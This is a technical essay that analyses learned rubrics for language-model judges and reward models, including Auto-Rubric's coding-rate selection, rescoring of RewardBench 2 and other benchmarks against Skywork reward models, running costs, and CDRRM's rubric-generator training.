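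Adding an exact duplicate to the two unrelated criteria raises ε²|R| to 0.75. The determinant becomes 8.56, and the score drops to 1.073. The score drops because the duplicate adds no new direction but increases |R|, which shrinks the contribution of the other criteria. A third unrelated criterion would have raised the score to 1.271.

When new batches mostly restate old criteria, even the best additions raise the score little or not at all. Auto-Rubric therefore ends the search when the gain stays below 0.002 for two batches in a row. On HelpSteer3, the search ended after seven batches, a total of 70 pairs (1.5% of the training set), and produced about 60 criteria. The default settings in ModelScope's tutorial are the same, but they also cap the number of criteria at 200.

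The procedure takes little compute. Ten rounds on 70 pairs, with one call to write and one to judge for each pair in each round, would take at most 1,400 model calls. The actual number is probably a few hundred, since most pairs pass in the first round.

### The finished rubric

In the last step, a language model sorts the roughly 60 criteria under headings and writes several specific checks for each. The HelpSteer3 rubric has five headings:

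- factual accuracy, including consistency with established fiction, and no invented material
- strict adherence to the structure, format and other requirements in the prompt
- clarity, concision and good organisation
- thorough and detailed coverage of everything the prompt asks for
- fidelity to characters, tone and setting in stories and role-play

Xie and colleagues measured how each heading performed on its own. The table gives the share of pairs on which a heading led to a clear preference, how often that preference matched the label, and how many points of accuracy the rubric lost without the heading.

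| Heading | Clear preference (%) | Matches label (%) | Loss if removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Adherence to the prompt | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Clarity | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Thoroughness | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| Narrative fidelity | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

No heading is a strong predictor alone. Removing clarity hurt the rubric's predictions most, followed by removing accuracy. The results for narrative fidelity are odd because the judge preferred one answer under that heading on 72% of pairs, and so many prompts probably didn't involve stories or role-play. The judge may apply the heading loosely, or it may decide which answer is better overall and then score each heading to match. In the second case, the headings would be much less independent than they look.

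The headings are general, but many of the checks in the 2025 version are specific. One accuracy check concerns the plot of the video game *Undertale*, and another gives *Steamboat Willie* as the right answer to a question about early sound cartoons. A clarity check covers how to reply to "Thank you". These checks come from individual training pairs and can hardly help a judge with anything else.

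The rubric in the revised paper covers the same five subjects with far more general checks, such as keeping to the persona the prompt specifies. Both versions of the paper report the same RewardBench 2 score for Qwen3-8B with a learned rubric, so it is unclear which version of the rubric produced that score.

### What each step contributes

Xie and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the procedure and tested the resulting rubrics with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

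| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Full procedure | 82.27 | 88.11 |
| One attempt per pair, no revision | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Retries without seeing the failed criteria | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Random selection from the pool | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Flat list, no headings | 81.14 | 87.41 |
| Headings only, no specific checks | 80.77 | 87.59 |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If two rubrics lead to different outcomes on 10% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 1.1-point gain from adding headings is therefore weak evidence, but the gains of 2.4 points from revision and 3.2 from selection are harder to attribute to chance. OpenJudge leaves the grouping step off by default.

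On RewardBench 2, criteria from a single attempt add 4.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the full rubric, and letting the writer see its failed criteria makes almost no difference. On RM-Bench, a single attempt adds only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the full rubric, and retries in which the writer can't see its failed criteria do slightly worse than a single attempt. Criteria that pass after the writer has seen and revised its failed ones may be better at directing the judge to the subtle errors in RM-Bench's rejected responses, but the RM-Bench scores come from a single run of the judge, and Xie and colleagues didn't report repeated runs of each variant.

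In the headings-only row, five sentences asking for accuracy, compliance, clarity, thoroughness and narrative consistency account for 78% of the gain on RewardBench 2 and 79% on RM-Bench. A competent person could write those sentences without seeing any preference pairs. This fits the view that the judge can already recognise what people prefer and mainly needs to be prompted to check for it. It doesn't prove that view, because the pairs may have helped the writer choose these five subjects over other plausible ones. The specific checks add another 1.5 points on RewardBench 2. Advice about *Undertale* can't directly account for much of this, but concrete cases may show how literally the judge should apply the headings.

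Random selection did surprisingly badly, given that Findeis and colleagues found no consistent benefit from removing duplicates. One possible reason is that a random subset contains many criteria about the same thing, so the grouping step produces a narrower rubric. Inverse Constitutional AI is partly protected against this because its final ranking favours rules that apply to many pairs.

Changing the model that writes the criteria had a much larger effect than changing the pairs. Judging by the spread across the five repetitions with different pairs, two runs would typically differ by about half a point on RewardBench 2. GPT-4o scored 71.96 with no rubric, 74.53 with a rubric it wrote itself, and 79.02 with one written by Qwen3-32B. The 4.5-point gap between the two rubrics is about nine times that typical difference, so much of the rubric's value must come from the model that wrote it.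 The stability across samples of pairs with Qwen3-32B as the writer therefore might not hold for other models.

Xie and colleagues also used the comparison to choose a rubric writer for their main experiments. They tested three, the third being Claude Sonnet 4, and chose Qwen3-32B because its rubrics helped other judges most on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They later reported their main results on the same benchmarks. Choosing among three candidates can't inflate a score by much, but the method did depend somewhat on the benchmark labels as well as the 70 pairs.

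### Does the early stop show that preferences are simple?

The flattening coding rate is weak evidence that only a few criteria underlie human preferences, because the curve would flatten in almost any case. For embeddings of length 1, the coding rate can't exceed 1/(2ε²), which is 2 when ε is 0.5, no matter how many criteria there are or how much they differ. Ten completely unrelated criteria give a coding rate of 1.68, and sixty give 1.94.

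If every pair produced one criterion with no similarity to any other, then with ε = 0.5 the gain per batch would drop below 0.002 at the fifteenth batch, and the stopping rule would end the search after 160 pairs, or 3.5% of the HelpSteer3 training set. A smaller ε would only postpone the stop. The formula is therefore partly responsible for the search ending early. The search must have stopped at 70 pairs instead of 160 because the real criteria resemble one another.

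They could do so for reasons unrelated to the annotators. The writer may reuse its own standards, and the prompt itself suggests subjects such as factual correctness, clarity, completeness and style. Embedding models also tend to score any two sentences of the same form as somewhat similar. And similar wording doesn't imply similar verdicts. "Prefer the more detailed answer" and "prefer the less detailed answer" differ by one word and would probably have close embeddings, but they lead to opposite verdicts. Selection by coding rate might discard one of them as a near-duplicate. Conversely, "be concise" and "leave out background the user already knows" could lead to the same verdict on most pairs but count as two separate directions.

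The prompt for the grouping step tells the model to produce no more than five headings, which is the default in ModelScope's tutorial, so the number five isn't a discovery either. With a limit of eight, the model might well have produced eight.

Comparing data sources gives the claim somewhat better support. Xie and colleagues also learned a rubric from UltraFeedback, which has different prompts and takes its labels from GPT-4. Four of its five headings closely match the HelpSteer3 rubric: accuracy, explicit requirements, clarity and depth. The fifth is ethical responsibility and attention to the user's goals, where the HelpSteer3 rubric has narrative fidelity. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the two rubrics averaged 89.07 and 89.10 across the benchmarks. One would expect this similarity if people and GPT-4 apply the same few standards. But Qwen3-32B wrote both rubrics, so its own tendencies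 could also explain it.

Practical advice on the number of pairs rests on similarly indirect evidence. OpenJudge recommends 50 to 100 labelled examples for a learned rubric. For fewer than 50, it suggests collecting more or using a rubric that a language model writes from a task description. These are sensible starting points for general-purpose judging, where the five headings would be useful anyway. They give little guidance on how many pairs a specialised preference needs, because the sample may miss a rare criterion. If a criterion matters for 2% of prompts, a random sample of 70 has a 24% chance of missing it, and even if the sample includes it, the search can stop before reaching it.

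Two later papers apply different parts of the procedure to images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) writes criteria for individual pairs of images, verifies that they support the original preference, and has a language model group them, much as Auto-Rubric does for text. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) selects criteria by fitting a logistic regression to the labels, with one weight per criterion and a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes unhelpful ones to zero. It keeps the most predictive criteria and their weights, so the rubric specifies how to trade one criterion off against another, whereas Auto-Rubric leaves this to the judge.

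Selection of this kind would also allow a better test of whether preferences are simple, because it would identify duplicate criteria by their verdicts, not their wording. Researchers could add preference pairs in batches and measure accuracy on held-out labels as the number of criteria with non-zero weights grows. If a handful of criteria kept predicting new labels as well as a much longer list, that would be evidence that the preferences themselves are simple, and not just Qwen3-32B's descriptions of them.

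## Benchmark comparisons with fully trained reward models

On RewardBench 2, a Qwen3-8B judge with the 70-pair rubric scores 80.91%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which starts from the same language model, scores 78.20%. These percentages come from different scoring rules, and under a common rule the judge's lead disappears. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), the first version of Xie and colleagues' paper, offers the two percentages as evidence that a learned rubric can beat full training.

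### What the averages compare

Xie and colleagues used four benchmarks. The table gives the scores as published, so the scoring problem affects some of its columns.

| System | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, five example pairs in the prompt | 90.18 | 72.57 | 86.83 | 67.71 | 79.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 92.93 | 74.37 | 86.90 | 73.14 | 81.84 |
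| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 81.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rubric | 93.50 | 80.91 | 88.28 | 75.71 | 84.60 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 90.93 |

Qwen3-8B, used as a zero-shot judge with time to reason and no preference pairs, scores almost the same as the Skywork model built from it, which was trained on 26 million pairs to output a single number. The judge therefore already achieves, without a rubric, most of the performance that appears to come from a 70-pair rubric.

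Adding the rubric raises the zero-shot judge's average by 2.8 points. The weights and benchmark items stay the same, so the gain comes from the added text, though other text might have worked as well. Inverse Constitutional AI, which selects its rules quite differently, averages 84.45, only 0.15 points below the learned rubric. In some of Xie and colleagues' comparisons, the learned rubric scored lower than the generic judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, which requires no preference pairs.

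Putting five labelled pairs directly into the prompt lowered the average by 2.5 points. The three larger Qwen3 judges also lost between 1.0 and 2.3 points. This doesn't isolate the value of the labels, because the prompt held only five pairs rather than 70, and long examples may distract a judge from the case it is judging. It does show that adding labelled pairs to the prompt can make a judge worse, while a page of instructions makes it better.

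The 40M model in the last row is the experimental Skywork release that was also trained on discarded pairs with flipped labels. It is about the same size as the Qwen3-8B judge and beats it by 6.3 points. *Auto-Rubric* includes only the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 among its baselines and reports that the much larger Qwen3-235B with a learned rubric scored highest on all four benchmarks. The 40M model, which Liu and colleagues had published three months earlier, scores higher on three of them, while Qwen3-235B wins on JudgeBench by 86.3 to 83.4.

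### Rescoring RewardBench 2

The Skywork figure follows the official rule from Malik and colleagues, an unweighted mean of the six subsets. In the order Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math, Safety, Focus and Ties, the Qwen version's scores give

(79.8 + 49.1 + 77.0 + 94.0 + 96.4 + 72.9) / 6 = 78.2

For Qwen3-32B with the learned rubric, the same calculation gives

(74.5 + 52.5 + 86.3 + 87.5 + 93.1 + 82.4) / 6 = 79.4

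Xie and colleagues report 82.27. Weighting each subset by its number of prompts reproduces their figure:

(475 × 74.5 + 160 × 52.5 + 183 × 86.3 + 450 × 87.5 + 495 × 93.1 + 102 × 82.4) / 1,865 = 82.3

RM-Gallery, the software library that Xie and colleagues released with the paper, also calculates the overall score by dividing correct items by valid items across the whole benchmark. This gives the prompted model qwen3-max-preview 80.27%, although its six subset scores average 77.95%.

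| Subset (prompts) | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | Qwen3-32B, learned rubric | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (495) | 92.9 | 93.1 | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| Factuality (475) | 65.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Safety (450) | 77.1 | 87.5 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Math (183) | 85.8 | 86.3 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following (160) | 46.9 | 52.5 | 49.1 | 66.2 |
| Ties (102) | 56.9 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
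| Unweighted mean (official) | 70.9 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| Every prompt equal | 75.6 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 88.7 |

If every prompt counts equally, Skywork's Qwen model scores 84.3 and the Qwen3-8B judge with the rubric scores 80.91, so the judge's published lead of 2.7 points becomes a deficit of 3.4. Under the official rule, the two are probably about level. If the 8B judge lost the same 2.9 points as the 32B judge, it would score 78.0, against 78.2 for Skywork's model.

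The Ties subset complicates both calculations because Xie and colleagues' score for it omits the official margin component. A Ties prompt can have more than 20 responses, so the code from Ai2, the institute that made the benchmark, has a prompted model rate each response separately. RM-Gallery has the judge pick the best response from a list, which is easier if any correct answer counts. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves Ties out because the subset doesn't suit a judge that picks a single response.

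The headline claim still doesn't hold when Ties is excluded. Skywork's Qwen model gets about 1,499 of the other 1,763 prompts right. The 8B judge's 80.91% corresponds to 1,509 of all 1,865 prompts, so to match Skywork on the other five subsets, it must have got at most about ten of the 102 Ties prompts right. The 32B judge got 84 of them right. Without Ties, even the 32B judge's unweighted mean is 78.8, slightly below Skywork's 79.3.

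*Skill-RM* (2026), a paper on combining different evaluation criteria in one judge, repeats the mismatched figures. It lists 82.3 for Qwen3-32B with the rubric beside the official scores of 78.2 and 84.1 for the two Skywork models.

### The other three benchmarks

The published RM-Bench and JudgeBench scores have similar mismatches, and the one on JudgeBench understates the rubric judge's lead over Skywork's Qwen model. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding pairs. Based on its category scores, the Qwen model gets 108, 66, 46 and 31 of these right, which is 251 out of 350, or 71.7%. Averaging the four category scores instead gives 73.4%. The judge's 75.71% already counts all pairs equally, so counting the Qwen model's pairs the same way increases the judge's lead from 2.3 to 4.0 points.

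On RM-Bench, averaging the four domains lowers the 32B judge's score from 88.11 to about 84.2. Subtracting the same 3.9 points from the 8B judge's score gives 84.4, compared with 82.6 for Skywork.

| Benchmark | Published lead of the 8B judge over Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Lead with the same weighting for both |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | −0.2 | −0.2 (as published) |
| RewardBench 2 | +2.7 | −3.4 |
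| RM-Bench | +5.7 | about +1.8 |
| JudgeBench | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | about +0.5 |

The corrected average depends on an estimate for RM-Bench, and a half-point gap is too small to show which system is better. The two appear about equally accurate overall but have different strengths. On RewardBench 2, the 32B judge leads Skywork's Qwen model by nine points in maths and three on precise instructions, where it helps to write out a solution or check a constraint word by word. It trails by five points on factuality and more than six on safety.

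Stronger models show a similar split. In Liu and colleagues' JudgeBench results, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a zero-shot judge at high effort, gets 89.8% of the reasoning pairs and all of the coding pairs right, while the 40M Skywork model gets 78.6% and 85.7%. On knowledge pairs, where extra reasoning can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know, Skywork leads with 79.9% to o3-mini's 67.5%.

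Gaps of two or three points may not matter much to a developer who wants a reward model for RLHF. Malik and colleagues ran RLHF on one language model using each of nine reward models in turn, which scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2. The resulting models all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of standard tests. In best-of-N sampling, the same reward models produced averages from 48.0 to 53.8, so the benchmark differences matter more for that use.

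### Where the rubric helps

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the rubric increased the number of correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 by about 125. About 46 of these were in Safety, 42 in Factuality, 26 in Ties and 9 in Precise Instruction Following. Focus and Math gained one each, or 0.2 and 0.6 points. The judge already scored close to the maximum on Focus, and judging a maths answer depends on solving the problem, which a list of criteria doesn't help with.

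The 10.3-point gain on Safety is surprising because none of the five headings in the HelpSteer3 rubric concerns safety or refusal. In a typical Safety item, one response correctly declines a request and three comply, so the heading on strict adherence to the prompt should, if anything, favour the wrong responses. The UltraFeedback rubric has a heading on ethical responsibility, but with it Qwen3-32B scores 80.69 on the whole benchmark, 1.6 points less than with the HelpSteer3 rubric.

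So the rubric may help partly by making the judge examine each response before it chooses, almost regardless of the criteria. The warning against inventing facts could also have helped with requests that no model can answer honestly. Giving the judge an equally long rubric about irrelevant qualities would distinguish between these explanations.

Ties has the largest gain, 25.5 percentage points, and the advantage stays at around 20 points however many votes the judge gets. *Auto-Rubric* attributes the gain to ambiguous cases that the judge can't decide without a rubric. This seems to misread the subset's name, because the ties are between right answers and the judge only has to avoid the wrong ones. A criterion that puts accuracy first could plausibly help with that. The gain on Ties also has a large effect on the official overall score, which gives the subset's 102 prompts the same weight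 as the 495 in Focus. The rubric adds 8.5 points to Qwen3-32B's official score, compared with 6.7 if subsets are weighted by their number of prompts.

RM-Bench provides better evidence that the rubric corrects a known fault. On its hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, the rubric raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 77.7% to 82.4%, and in the chat domain from 37.0% to 50.9%. Style had misled the judge so often in chat that it did worse than guessing, and the rubric brought it up to about chance. The average across the four domains rose from about 68.6% to about 74.6%, compared with 70.1% for Skywork's Qwen model and 86.5% for its Llama model. With the rubric, the judge therefore scores higher on average than Skywork's Qwen model, but it is four times as large as that model, which was trained from Qwen3-8B.

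### Which judges benefit

| Judge | RewardBench 2, zero-shot | With learned rubric | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.80 | 45.36 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.96 | 79.02 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.37 | 80.91 | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.55 | 82.27 | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.30 | 81.66 | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.78 | 86.46 | 17% |

Judges in the middle of the range gain most from rubrics. Llama-3.1-8B, which has the most room for improvement, gained almost nothing, and Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the three judges in the comparison of rubric writers, gained only 0.2 to 1.2 points. A strong judge probably applies standards like accuracy and clarity without a rubric. If so, general-purpose rubrics will become less useful as judges improve, but rubrics that record unusual preferences could stay useful.

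*Auto-Rubric* describes the improvement as consistent across model sizes, with one large exception in its results: the HelpSteer3 rubric lowered Qwen3-14B's RM-Bench score from 87.70 to 83.15, while the UltraFeedback rubric raised it to 88.72. RM-Bench has nearly 12,000 comparisons, so a drop of 4.6 points is too large to be sampling noise. A rubric that suits two neighbouring models can still harm a third, so anyone adopting one should test it on the judge they intend to use.

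How a developer runs the judge can matter more than the rubric. RM-Gallery's documentation reports a score of 64.56 for Qwen3-32B on RewardBench 2, from a run in September 2025, while the paper reports 75.55 for the same model with no rubric. This 11-point difference exceeds the 6.7 points that the rubric added. Both runs used all 1,865 prompts and weighted them equally. Their scores are close on Safety, at 76.2 and 77.1, but differ by 20 points in maths and 18 on Focus. The paper's run had reasoning switched on and took a majority of ten votes. The documentation doesn't give the settings for its run, but such a large gap in maths suggests that the judge answered without reasoning first.

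### Running costs

The 8B judge needed ten votes per prompt, each with written reasoning, to reach 80.91%, while the scalar Skywork model reads each response once and writes nothing. Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens, each of the four responses has 400, the rubric has 600, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per vote. Each vote then takes 3,300 tokens, and ten votes take 33,000. The Skywork model reads the prompt with each response separately, which takes 2,000 tokens in total. For models of the same size, the judge therefore uses about 16 times as much computation. The judge also takes longer than this ratio implies, because a language model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time.

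Training the scalar model takes far more computation at the outset. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much computation as processing it in use. If a preference pair has 1,000 tokens, one pass over 26 million pairs takes as much computation as processing 78 billion tokens. The judge uses 31,000 more tokens per prompt than the scalar model, which would cancel this saving after about 2.5 million prompts. The estimate leaves out the cost of labelling and filtering the pairs, which would raise the break-even point, perhaps by a lot.

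Using fewer votes reduces the number of tokens the judge processes. In Xie and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, the judge with the rubric scored 6 to 7 points higher than the zero-shot judge at every number of votes from 1 to 30. With a single vote, the judge in the example would process only 1.65 times as many tokens as the scalar model, but its absolute accuracy would be lower and it would be less likely to match a trained model.

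### The claimed 370,000-fold saving in data

Xie and colleagues calculate that they used about 370,000 times fewer preference pairs than Skywork (70 versus 26 million), but the two sets of pairs did different jobs. Skywork's pairs had to train a new output layer, which starts with random weights and can't rank responses. The 70 pairs had to improve a zero-shot judge that, going by the published averages, already matched the finished Skywork model's accuracy without using any pairs.

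The ratio would fall to about 4,100 if we counted only the 290,000 curated pairs that let an early Skywork model pass the previous best open model. The count of 70 also leaves out the expert comments that came with the labels.

The count also leaves out Qwen3's own post-training, but Skywork's model benefited from that too, because it also started from Qwen3-8B. Malik and colleagues measured how much general post-training helps by training reward models on the same mixture of about 350,000 pairs, starting from language models before and after post-training. Starting from the post-trained model raised the RewardBench 2 score from 64.9 to 72.8 for Llama 8B and from 68.2 to 73.3 for Qwen 7B, a gain of five to eight points that the 350,000 pairs alone did not provide.

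A prompted judge relies more heavily on this inheritance because it has little else to draw on. The results support the claim that someone who already has a capable judge can improve it with 70 or fewer preference pairs. They don't provide an estimate of how many pairs it takes to learn human preferences from scratch.

### Current standing on RewardBench 2

Trained models hold the top of the published scores under either weighting. The table includes both where subset scores allow it.

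| System | Official mean | Every prompt equal |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, learned rubric | – | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, zero-shot | – | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 79.5 | 80.4 |

Contextual AI's LMUnit is a language model trained to score responses against written criteria. When every prompt is weighted equally, the much smaller 40M model scores more than four points higher than Qwen3-235B with a rubric, although their published scores are nearly identical, at 86.5 and 86.46 respectively.

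Researchers still used the July 2025 Skywork models as reference points a year later. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) includes the Llama version among its trained baselines. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, reprints an RM-Bench comparison in which the 40M model ranks first with a score of 96.0.

The scores for prompted models are more out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which scored 76.5, were leading models in mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. Gemini 2.5 Pro already beat the 40M model in maths, by 89.8 to 83.1, and trailed it most on Focus, by 80.5 to 99.2. Focus tests whether the judge notices that a fluent answer addresses a slightly different question, and Qwen3-32B scored 93 on it with no rubric. A newer prompted model could therefore close much of the gap without any preference pairs, and a general-purpose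 rubric would then add even less.

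## Experiments on training a rubric writer with a few thousand pairs

A fixed rubric can only contain criteria that apply to almost any prompt. The rubric that Xie and colleagues learned from HelpSteer3 includes strict adherence to the prompt as a criterion, but the judge still has to work out what the prompt requires and which requirements distinguish the two responses. Even with this rubric, Qwen3-32B scored lowest on the Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2.

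Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Rubric System* that no rubric written in advance can anticipate which qualities will matter in a particular comparison. In their system, an untrained judge lists the differences between two responses, writes weighted criteria for that pair, and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. They used about 2,000 labelled pairs to refine its general guidelines for writing criteria, and the model that proposed edits received only the overall accuracy of each version. Accuracy on 2,000 pairs can take only 2,001 values, so each test revealed at most 11 bits about the labels. This makes overfitting harder than if the model had access to the pairs.

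A rubric generator avoids this problem by writing a new rubric for each prompt, but it is awkward to train because preference datasets don't contain the right rubrics. One solution is to have a larger model write rubrics, keep those that lead a judge to the labelled winner, and train a smaller model on them. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes rubrics and is rewarded when a judge using them picks the labelled winner.

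### How CDRRM makes its training examples

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, trained Qwen3-8B by imitation. The larger Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics for it to imitate, in three steps:

1. It profiles each response separately on whichever of eight dimensions are relevant, such as factual accuracy, completeness and safety. Each finding has a status, such as pass or fail, a severity from 0 to 3, a quotation from the response as evidence, and the part of the prompt that the finding relates to.
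2. It contrasts the two profiles and writes as few rules as possible that separate the responses. Most are "hard rules" that a response either passes or fails. Vaguer "principles" serve only as tie-breakers.
3. A language model compares the two responses using the rubric, and the rubric survives only if the verdict matches the label.

Qwen3-8B then learns to write the surviving rubric from the prompt and both responses, without the profiles. A second Qwen3-8B acts as the judge, either untrained or trained on another 3,000 examples for which Qwen3-235B wrote the justifications.

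The label affects the training data mainly through the filter in the third step. The instructions for the second step tell the model not to assume which answer is better, although the required output includes a field for the expected winner. The filter can pass on at most 3,000 bits from 3,000 labels. If the average rubric has 200 tokens, the generator also trains on about 600,000 tokens written by Qwen3-235B. Most of what the generator learns must therefore come from Qwen3-235B.

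### A truncated executive summary

In one RM-Bench example, the task is to write an executive summary of LottaDigital.com. Response A is a single sentence that describes the company as a digital marketing agency and lists its services. Response B is a long report with headings and bullet points, and it breaks off after the word "Client". The benchmark labels A as the better response. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B picked B for being comprehensive and well structured, and missed that it was cut off.

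A profile would list B as failing on completeness, with the unfinished line as evidence. The trained generator skips the profiles and writes two hard rules: the summary must be complete and not cut off mid-sentence, and it must not include headers or bullet points that the user didn't request. B breaks both, so the judge picks A.

A generator that saw only the prompt would probably have omitted the first rule, because people rarely think to specify that an answer should finish. The second rule is less convincing because the user didn't forbid headings, many executive summaries have them, and the instructions for profiling ban new requirements. Neither rule concerns whether the claims about the company are true, although the rejected response in RM-Bench usually contains a planted error. B lists software development among the services and A doesn't, so this may be the planted error. If it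 is, the rubric led to the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the error.

### Scores and ablations

Liu, Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a judge under four conditions. For the second row of the table, they trained the generator on rubrics that Qwen3-235B wrote in one step, without profiles.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
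| Rubric learned without profiles | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| CDRRM rubric, untrained judge | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| CDRRM rubric, trained judge | 92.0 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 87.0 |

With the CDRRM rubrics, the untrained judge slightly outscored BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a fully trained generative reward model of the same size that averages 85.2. Training the judge as well added 1.2 points to the average but nothing on RM-Bench. With Qwen3-14B in place of Qwen3-8B, the untrained judge averaged 87.6 and the trained one 88.3.

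The profiles account for most of the gain. On RM-Bench, one-step rubrics added only 0.3 points to the no-rubric score, and rubrics learned from profiles added another 11.1. Profiling involves searching each response for faults and quoting them, which should help with RM-Bench's subtle errors. It also gives Qwen3-235B more time to work out which response is better, and the generator may learn to do the same.

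The gains vary by question type. On the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, the untrained judge scored 86.5%, compared with 78.6% for R3-Qwen3-8B, a trained model with the same base. On the Reasoning section (maths and code), the untrained judge scored 90.3%, compared with 96.7% for R3-Qwen3-8B.

### How much of the gain survives a better baseline

The no-rubric score of 74.7% on RM-Bench is low for Qwen3-8B. Xie and colleagues report 86.9% for the same model as a zero-shot judge with reasoning on. The rubric judge's prompt template, in the appendix to *CDRRM*, ends with the command that turns off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The appendix doesn't include the no-rubric judge's prompt, but that judge presumably ran without reasoning too.

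Liu, Yan and colleagues also say they used official scoring scripts. If switching to RM-Bench's official domain average lowered the 86.9% by 3.9 points, as it did Qwen3-32B's score with a learned rubric, the result would be about 83%.

| Qwen3-8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench, averaged by domain |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric, as reported in *CDRRM* | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| No rubric, with reasoning | 92.9 | about 83 |
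| CDRRM rubric, without reasoning | 90.4 | 86.1 |

The gain on RM-Bench shrinks from 11.4 points to about 3 when the baseline is the reasoning judge, and the 10.7-point gain on RewardBench becomes a 2.5-point loss. The average gain over the two benchmarks is then close to zero, so a developer could get about the same accuracy by switching reasoning on, without preference pairs or a second model. RMB has no comparable reasoning baseline, so it is unclear whether the 5.9-point gain there would also shrink.

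The rubrics still clearly help a judge that answers without reasoning, perhaps because reading both responses and writing down what separates them is a form of reasoning, done by a different model. They might also help a judge that does reason, but Liu, Yan and colleagues didn't test this. The fixed rubric from 70 pairs gives a rough idea of the gain to expect. It raised the scores of Qwen3-8B with reasoning by 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 on RewardBench.

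### Could the rubric rationalise a verdict?

CDRRM's generator reads both responses before it writes the criteria, so it could pick a response first and then write criteria that favour it. This wouldn't invalidate the benchmark scores, because the generator doesn't see the test labels and can pick the wrong response. But it would change what the scores mean, because the trained generator, rather than the frozen judge, may have determined which response wins.

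In a geometry example in the appendix, the generated rubric even contains the answer. The user asks for the radius r of four equal circles that surround a circle of radius 1 and whose centres form a square. The correct answer is 1 + √2. One rule in the rubric requires the response to arrive at r = 1 + √2, so the judge only has to check which response contains that number. The generator either solved the problem or copied the value from response A. If it had copied the value from response B, the judge would have picked B.

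Other rubrics in the appendix depend less on the responses. In a programming example, the user specifies an oddly spelled function name and one response "corrects" it. The rubric requires the exact name, a rule that a generator could have written from the prompt alone.

Liu, Yan and colleagues report no ablation in which the generator sees only the prompt, which would show how much the rubrics depend on reading the answers. RM-Bench allows another test, because it has nine comparisons for each prompt that pair the same two answers in different styles. Researchers could write a rubric from one comparison and apply it to the other eight. A rule about the radius would still work, but the rule against bullet points would favour the wrong answer whenever only the right one has bullet points.

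The simplest safeguard is to hide the responses from the rubric generator. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the generator sees only the instruction, and the judge then scores each response separately. The generator gets a reward of 1 if the preferred response scores higher and 0 for a tie or the wrong order, so the label influences what it learns but never appears in its input. The paper treats separating two given responses and staying faithful to the task as different goals, and measures both. For example, a rule against bullet points could separate two responses well but score badly on fidelity to the task.

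Hiding the responses also lets one rubric serve for every response to the same prompt. A generator can still solve a maths problem and put the answer in the rubric, but that seems harmless if the answer is right, because the rubric then favours no particular response in advance.

### The data curve and the deletion test

CDRRM's generator comes close to its best performance with few examples. With Qwen3-8B as an untrained judge, the average was 85.6 after training on 1,000 examples, 85.8 after 3,000 and 86.0 after 12,000. The trained judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, with no further gain up to 20,000.

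Liu, Yan and colleagues conclude that writing rubrics is easy to learn. The training settings suggest that the generator learned little that was new to it. It saw each example once, in batches of 128, so 3,000 examples gave about 24 weight updates. With the same settings, 1,000 examples would give only eight. Eight updates can teach a model a format and habits such as looking for concrete faults and writing few rules, but are unlikely to teach it much about what people prefer.

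The curve has no point for Qwen3-8B with the same instructions but no training. That model might already score close to 85, or only 76. Without that result, or results for 70 or 300 examples, nobody can tell how many of the 3,000 pairs were necessary.

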